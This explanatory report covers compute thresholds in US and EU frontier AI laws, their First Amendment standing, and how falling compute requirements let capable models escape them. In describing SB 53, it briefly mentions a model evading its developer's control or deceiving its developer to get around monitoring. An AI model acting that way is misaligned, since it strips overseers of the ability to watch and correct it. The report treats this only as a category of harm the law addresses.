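# How small, efficient AI models fall outside the training-compute thresholds in frontier AI laws

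## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff that brings an AI model under a law if training it took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used such thresholds since 2023 to separate the few very large general-purpose models they want to supervise for rare but very serious harms from the many smaller ones they would rather leave alone. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations in American laws and 10^25 in European law. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, which makes the test easy to apply. But they keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation, so a model can fall below the threshold and still be capable enough to concern lawmakers.

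### Counting the operations

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the calculation, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words and average about three quarters of an English word.

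Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens from websites, books and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever led to high scores. Post-training used to take a small share of the total computation, but some developers have devoted much more to it since "reasoning" models arrived in late 2024.

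The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps. It is an amount of work, like the distance on a car's odometer, and should not be confused with the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. For pre-training there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparisons between distant tokens in a long text. Omitting them hardly matters for most models, but it could matter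 for one whose training compute is close to a legal threshold.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, which includes only those used to process a given token. A model can therefore be huge on disk and still take fairly little compute to train.

Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Another 340 billion tokens, about one per cent more text, would put the model over it. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a sixteenth of the American threshold and also below the European one. The developer would need nearly 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^26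 with a model that size.

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at 2025 prices. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2023 to 2025, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly five months on 20,000 chips, and a common rental price in 2025 was $2 per chip-hour. The estimate excludes salaries, experiments and failed attempts, and newer chips reduce the cost. California's legislators used a similar figure in 2024, when their bill SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million.

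### The laws and their numbers

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase later drafters copied. (Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, which some chips use to save time.) The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act in 2024. California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, but its successor, SB 53, became the first American frontier AI statute. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

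| Law | Trigger | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 | Report training activity, protection of the model's parameters and safety-test results to the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | In application for these models since 2 August 2025 | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
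| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Safety protocol before training; shutdown capability; annual outside audits; incident reports within 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework and risk assessments |
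| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same two numbers as SB 53 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models, in a statute closely related to SB 53 | Enacted in 2026 | Safeguards with annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US, H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Bill before the House; one sponsor is rewriting it | Transparency and incident reports; audits for large developers; licensed outside verifiers for the largest |

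Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk". The provider may contest that presumption, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less compute. The American statutes instead define the models they cover by a compute threshold, so a model below it cannot be covered.

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than any law now in force in the United States. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 omits: the shutdown capability, the safety duties before training, the annual audits, and penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. SB 53 kept the compute threshold. It passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's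 *CA SB53* (2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York has since brought its law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment defines a large developer by California's test of $500 million in revenue, instead of by spending on computation, and drops a clause on models distilled from larger ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both laws use the same compute threshold and the same definition of catastrophic risk. But New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to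 file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for a new oversight office. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and universities doing academic research are exempt.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier safeguards, according to *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), from the policy news site Broadband Breakfast. Utah's HB 286 would have used both of California's numbers. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

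Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026. It copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, then classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding three years. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The regulator could raise these thresholds, including the one for compute, but could not lower them.

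The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with each tier. Every developer above 10^26 would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safeguards continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but this power also would not cover a model below the threshold.

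The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. If that version had passed, states probably could not have adopted a lower compute threshold for those duties. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, but the full text was still to come ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

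### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 is the American law already in force, and most of the others are based on it. Its text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), defines four terms, each building on the one before. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to, so a company can have duties before its model exists. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar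 year.

The law is aimed at "catastrophic risk", and defines it narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model (building, storing, using or deploying it) will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

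- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the specified scale of harm and a specified kind of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as alternatives. The statute also excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

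Every frontier developer has four duties, whatever its revenue. First, it must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report need only give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Second, it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Third, it must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Fourth, it must not silence or punish safety staff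 who report serious dangers.

Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year. The framework explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, act on the results, protect the model's parameters from theft and respond to incidents. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally, and provide an anonymous channel for staff concerns. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company above 10^26 has reporting duties but faces no fine for breaching them, although its employees can sue over retaliation.

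Most of these duties apply to particular models as well as to companies. The framework covers a developer's frontier models, each new frontier model needs its own transparency report, and incident reports are compulsory only for frontier models. The biggest laboratory in California can therefore release a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without a transparency report or a published risk assessment. If that model later causes harm, the statute encourages the developer to report the incident but does not require it. A company whose largest model is below the threshold has no duties under the act. The definition of catastrophic risk in the act's main chapter also depends on the threshold, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as posing such a risk, whatever it can do.

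The one exception is in the whistleblower provisions of California's Labor Code, where the definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer who warns of a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models has the same protection as one who warns about its largest, but an employee of a company with no frontier model does not have this protection.

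The drafters knew that the threshold might miss some risks. In the act's opening findings, the Legislature declares that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

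## Why count computation instead of judging what a model can do or say?

The threshold's own drafters expected it to miss some dangerous models. The usual justification for using it anyway is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities anyone could examine. Another justification applies only in the United States, where the Constitution makes a law that depends on what someone says much harder to defend than one that depends on an arithmetic total.

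### The practical case

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler compare training compute with other measures a regulator might use, such as test results, risk estimates and user numbers. They accept that some of these are better guides to danger. But a developer can't get test results until it has a model to test, or count users until it releases the model. It can estimate compute while still planning the training run, which is why SB 53 can impose duties during training.

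Heim and Koessler point out that outsiders can also check the compute figure, because cloud companies record how many chips they rent out and for how long. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of getting caught.

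However, there is no standard way to count training computation, so the same model can have different totals under different rules. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total when they wrote and many different companies may fine-tune the same model. The recitals of the EU AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, while SB 53 includes a developer's own later fine-tuning.

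A high compute threshold also spares small developers, because start-ups, universities and individual researchers cannot afford the largest training runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this among six advantages of compute. Transformer makes the same point against the alternative that Newsom seemed to prefer, judging a model by its actual risks regardless of its size. Someone would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, and only the largest companies could easily pay for them. This is a strong objection to testing every model, but a weaker one to a law that uses some other cheap method to choose which models to test.

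None of these advantages would matter if compute had nothing to do with ability. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of the error in its guesses about the next token, from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

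L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. The first term is the error that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the developer trains it on more text.

For the earlier model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, or 0.17 above the minimum. For the model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, just under the American threshold, it gives about 1.80, or 0.11 above the minimum. Nearly sixteen times as much compute therefore cuts the loss above the minimum by about a third. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to much smaller training runs, so these results only illustrate the shape of the curve. Extra compute reliably lowers the loss,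 but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical skills can appear in jumps. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply once training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which marks an almost correct answer as wrong. But according to the article, all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On either view, a regulator who knows a model's compute can predict its loss fairly well but its specific dangerous skills rather badly. Each scaling law also describes only one way of building and training models, and a developer with better methods gets a lower loss than it predicts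 from the same compute.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler, like the Institute for Law & AI's article, treat the threshold as a first filter, not a measure of risk. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing it should give regulators information about a model and make its developer spend money on understanding the dangers. Compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards the developer must adopt, because tests of the finished model are a better basis.

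SB 53 partly fits this scheme, since most of its duties are to assess, report and publish. But Heim and Koessler also warn that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. SB 53 has no second way to identify such models, whereas the European Commission can designate models that fall below the EU's threshold.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which regulate speech based on its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts normally apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws. The government then needs only an important interest, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary.

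The leading case is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The town of Gilbert, Arizona, had separate rules for political signs, ideological signs and temporary signs that directed people to an event. The rules for event signs were much stricter. A small church sued because it used such signs to advertise its Sunday services. The Supreme Court held that the rules were content-based because they depended on each sign's message, even though the town had nothing against the church.

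The Court limited this principle in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin barred companies from converting a billboard to a digital display if it advertised something located elsewhere. An official had to read the billboard to know whether the rule applied, but the Court held that the rule was neutral on its face. The official read it only to establish a location, and the rule treated every subject alike.

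Suppose a law covered any model that "can explain how to make a chemical weapon". To apply it, a regulator would have to ask the model about chemical weapons and grade its answers. Such a law looks more like Gilbert's rules than Austin's, because two models of the same size and cost could have different legal duties depending on the subject and quality of their answers.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) supports the comparison. A federal law barred people from giving expert advice to terrorist organisations, and the plaintiffs wanted to teach such organisations how to use international law peacefully. The Supreme Court treated the law as content-based in their case, because whether they could speak depended on what they planned to say. But it upheld the law on national security grounds, so a content-based rule about dangerous knowledge can survive. However, Barthold (2026), in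 *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, regards sweeping bans on expert advice from AI systems as content-based and expects them to fail strict scrutiny.

A regulator can count operations without reading anything the model produces. Paradis (2024) points out in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. If both training runs used the same number of operations, the two models would fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

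This argument for compute is an inference from court cases about signs and advice, not evidence of why any legislature chose a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* list only practical advantages. The European Union also chose compute, although the First Amendment does not apply there. Legal protection may be only a useful side effect of the threshold.

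The argument is open to challenge because a law with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government can justify it only by referring to what the speech says. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, and such help often consists of words. A challenger could say that the number of operations is just a proxy for judging those words. California could answer that it is concerned with mass death, whatever ideas a model expresses, and that the definition also covers cyberattacks and loss of control, which are conduct. California's answer seems stronger, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

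### Are weights and outputs speech at all?

If AI models are ordinary products and not speech, a court would uphold almost any rational rule about which ones a law covers, so the choice between compute and capability would not matter constitutionally. The nearest precedents concern computer code, and they do not settle whether AI models are speech.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without the export licence the government required. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible restrictions on AI, says the panel also decided that object code, the version for machines, is not speech, but the panel left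 that question open. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not a binding precedent.

Two other appeals courts also treated code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected the source code of encryption programs that a law professor wanted to post online. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a hacker magazine that had published a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech, but it upheld an order against publishing the program. The court said the law was content-neutral because it targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than the information its code conveyed to a reader.

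*Corley* supports the case for capability tests. If a court regards the ability to break into a computer as a function, a law could use that ability as its trigger and still be content-neutral. The same reasoning is harder to apply to a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the danger is in the explanation itself. Careful drafting might therefore protect only some capability triggers.

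A model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, are further from ordinary expression than source code is. Paradis quotes Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, who argue that weights will almost never be any human's expression because no human writes them or can read them. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, although it probably protects the algorithms.

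Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia Law School, disagrees. He argues that weights encode human writing that developers have carefully selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. He also thinks it doesn't matter that the raw numbers are unreadable, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a CD plays back what somebody recorded, while a model produces text that nobody chose in advance. Paradis acknowledges the difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive.

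A neutral trigger might not be enough if Paradis is right that any law aimed at the size of language models burdens the creation of speech and so needs strict scrutiny, as a law on the resolution of images would. His argument seems to go too far. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court treated music as protected expression but upheld New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park. It applied a form of intermediate scrutiny because the city was concerned about noise, not any message. A rule about computation is more like a rule about volume than a ban on particular songs, and SB 53 does not even cap computation. A separate objection is that a neutral law may still be unconstitutional if it singles out a few large speakers.

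The case for protecting a model's outputs is stronger, because people read them. Barthold relies on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the recipient's rights when it struck down a law that required Americans to confirm they wanted communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. By the same logic, a reader could have a right to a chatbot's answer even though no human wrote it. Barthold adds that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set limits on a model's answers. Mark and Scher take a narrower view. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to create, but that the model has no speech rights of its own.

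In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim. A federal judge in Florida, one of the first to consider whether a chatbot's words are speech, refused to dismiss the case, finding that the company had not explained why they were. The case later settled.

Developers are now making similar arguments against state laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the complaint describes developing a model as an "expressive act". Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) notes that xAI cites *Moody* and claims that the law burdens its users' right to receive information. Until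 higher courts decide such questions, a compute threshold is a sensible precaution for a legislature, because it is probably content-neutral even if models turn out to be speech, and the legislature loses nothing by using one if they don't.

### Can a state make developers publish their risks?

A neutral threshold determines only which developers a law covers. SB 53 requires those developers to publish information, which regulates their speech. A developer could therefore accept the threshold and still challenge the publication requirements.

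*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply. The starting point is strict scrutiny, which very few disclosure laws survive, because a law that tells someone what to say is usually content-based. If the disclosure is commercial speech, roughly speech connected with buying and selling, a court may use the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. Under the mildest test, *Zauderer*, which most disclosure laws survive, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if this is reasonably related to its purpose and not too burdensome.

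The mildest test, from *Zauderer*, has become harder to rely on since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required certain pregnancy centres to post notices about their services and about state programmes that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. Other courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes, striking down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a substance in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

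The Ninth Circuit blocked two more California laws in 2024. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could make a company disclose its existing policies, but they objected to making it take positions on contested subjects. The other law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, because the companies had to give opinions about what was harmful.

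The first big test of AI disclosure requirements is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the March ruling of Judge Jesus Bernal, who declined to block the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, and he saw nothing in the statute meant to influence what the models say. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the milder test, and that he thought xAI might still win as the case developed.

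xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, although a lawyer supporting California's side expected the state to win. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

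The Ninth Circuit's decision on climate reporting in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* may be a better guide to SB 53. On 9 November 2026 the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it applied strict scrutiny to another law, which required companies to report their financial risks from climate change, and held that this law was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required companies to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a politically contested subject. The vote was 2 to 1, and the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports as well, according to National Law Review's *Ninth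 Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the parties can seek further review.

If a court applied the same distinction to SB 53, it would probably uphold the basic transparency report, because a model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product. The safety framework is less certain to survive, but it mainly describes the developer's own practices, which resemble the existing policies that the judges in *X Corp.* thought a state could make public. The summaries of catastrophic risk are the most vulnerable to challenge, because they require developers to predict uncertain events on a disputed subject, using the state's definition of catastrophe.

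Even there, California could reasonably reply that the summaries concern the developer's own product and that customers may want them when choosing a model. The law firm Akerman similarly compares Illinois SB 315 to securities law, because developers must publish their safety frameworks but the state does not tell them what their models should say. Still, a court could strike down the disclosures that best inform the public about danger and leave the compute threshold in place.

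Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the end of November 2026. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the federal government may challenge the RAISE Act's disclosure and framework duties as compelled speech.

In such a case, the threshold's imprecision could become a problem for the state, because courts applying strict or intermediate scrutiny examine how well a law fits its purpose. A challenger could quote the California Legislature's finding about the models that SB 53 leaves out and ask why one large developer must publish a risk assessment when the developer of an equally capable model trained with less compute need not. This argument would probably not defeat the law by itself, because the Supreme Court lets legislatures address a problem one part at a time. It would become more persuasive as more capable models appeared below the threshold.

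## How far do better algorithms lower the compute a capable model needs, and what did DeepSeek show?

A given number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better ways to build and train models. A fixed threshold would work best if that capability stayed roughly the same. Estimates of the rate of improvement differ widely, but the central ones imply that the compute needed for a given ability takes between seven months and a little over two years to fall tenfold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, whose test scores were comparable to those of leading American models. Its training took about a thirtieth of the compute at which the American laws now begin to apply.

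### Where the savings come from

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute. One way to raise it is the mixture-of-experts design, in which extra parameters give the model more room to store knowledge but add few operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates, based on earlier research, that this design gives the same performance for about half the compute.

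Better data also helps. Removing spam and duplicated pages, or adding more textbooks and computer code, can produce a better model from the same number of tokens. These gains are hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets came within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

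A developer can also save compute by better balancing the size of a model against the amount of text used to train it. An early scaling law from OpenAI favoured larger models and less text than the one Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that switching to the newer law cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

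Most other improvements are small, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues trained many small models, changing one component at a time, and found that most changes saved less than half the compute. They also tested the changes together, starting from an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. The combined changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Readers of a technical report that lists many innovations can therefore overestimate the total saving.

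Some improvements cut a developer's costs without cutting the number of operations. Chips can work faster and use less memory if they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, but a multiplication still counts as one operation, and the American definitions don't adjust for precision. Changes to attention, the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones, often have a similar effect. DeepSeek's V3 compresses the information it keeps about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when the model answers questions. Neither technique does much to bring a model below a compute threshold, and both may raise its training compute if the developer spends the savings on a longer training run.

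### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers often express the total gain as effective compute. This is the compute that a developer using the methods of some reference year would have needed to get the same result. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then

C_eff = C × g^t

Here C is the actual training compute and t is the number of years since the reference date. Assume g is 3 and the reference date is October 2023, when the 10^26 threshold first appeared. Three years later, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations has an effective compute of about 10^26, 27 times its actual compute, but its legal count is still 3.7 × 10^24.

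The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They then adjusted Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law so that each parameter and each token counted for more each year, and found the growth rates that best fit the recorded losses. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

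This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out improvements in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also measures how well a model predicts text, not what it can do. Over nine years the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues found no gain even half that size between any two models in their data. They warn against concluding that a tiny model using every modern technique could match a huge one.

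Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more directly. Working at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share their methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year.

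The calculation is very sensitive to k. The estimated fall in required compute is about fivefold a year using only the original Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The central estimate of six depends on only a dozen models from one company, four in each family.

Both estimates try to isolate improvements in method. A regulator with a fixed threshold has a more practical need to know how soon after one model reaches a dangerous level of ability another developer can reach it with less compute. There are reasons to expect this catch-up progress to be faster. The later developer knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on text generated by the earlier model.

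The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a score on a broad set of tests, list each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the compute falls. Across many score levels, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels with the most data puts the factor at nearly 60. The scores came from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks.

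These figures are rough. At individual score levels, the compute needed fell by between 2 and about 30,000 times a year. Many leading companies do not publish their training compute, so the first model listed may be one that used unusually large amounts of compute for its score, such as xAI's Grok 3, which makes the later fall look too steep. Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix to their 2025 paper and got estimates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They judged it less reliable than their main method.

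Still, examples of very fast catch-up are easy to find. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. A factor of three a year is almost certainly too low for catch-up progress in recent years, but nobody can say with much confidence whether the true figure is closer to 10 or 50.

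The time a tenfold fall takes, in years, is ln 10 / ln g.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a twofold fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: pre-training only | about 3 times | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: central estimate | about 6 times | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| Catch-up progress, median | 16 times | 3 months | 10 months |
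| Catch-up progress, weighted average | about 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, the last column gives the time before another developer could produce it with 10^26 and escape the American laws. If the ability first appears at 2 × 10^26, that time is only two to eight months. Regulators therefore get the least warning about abilities that first appear just above a threshold.

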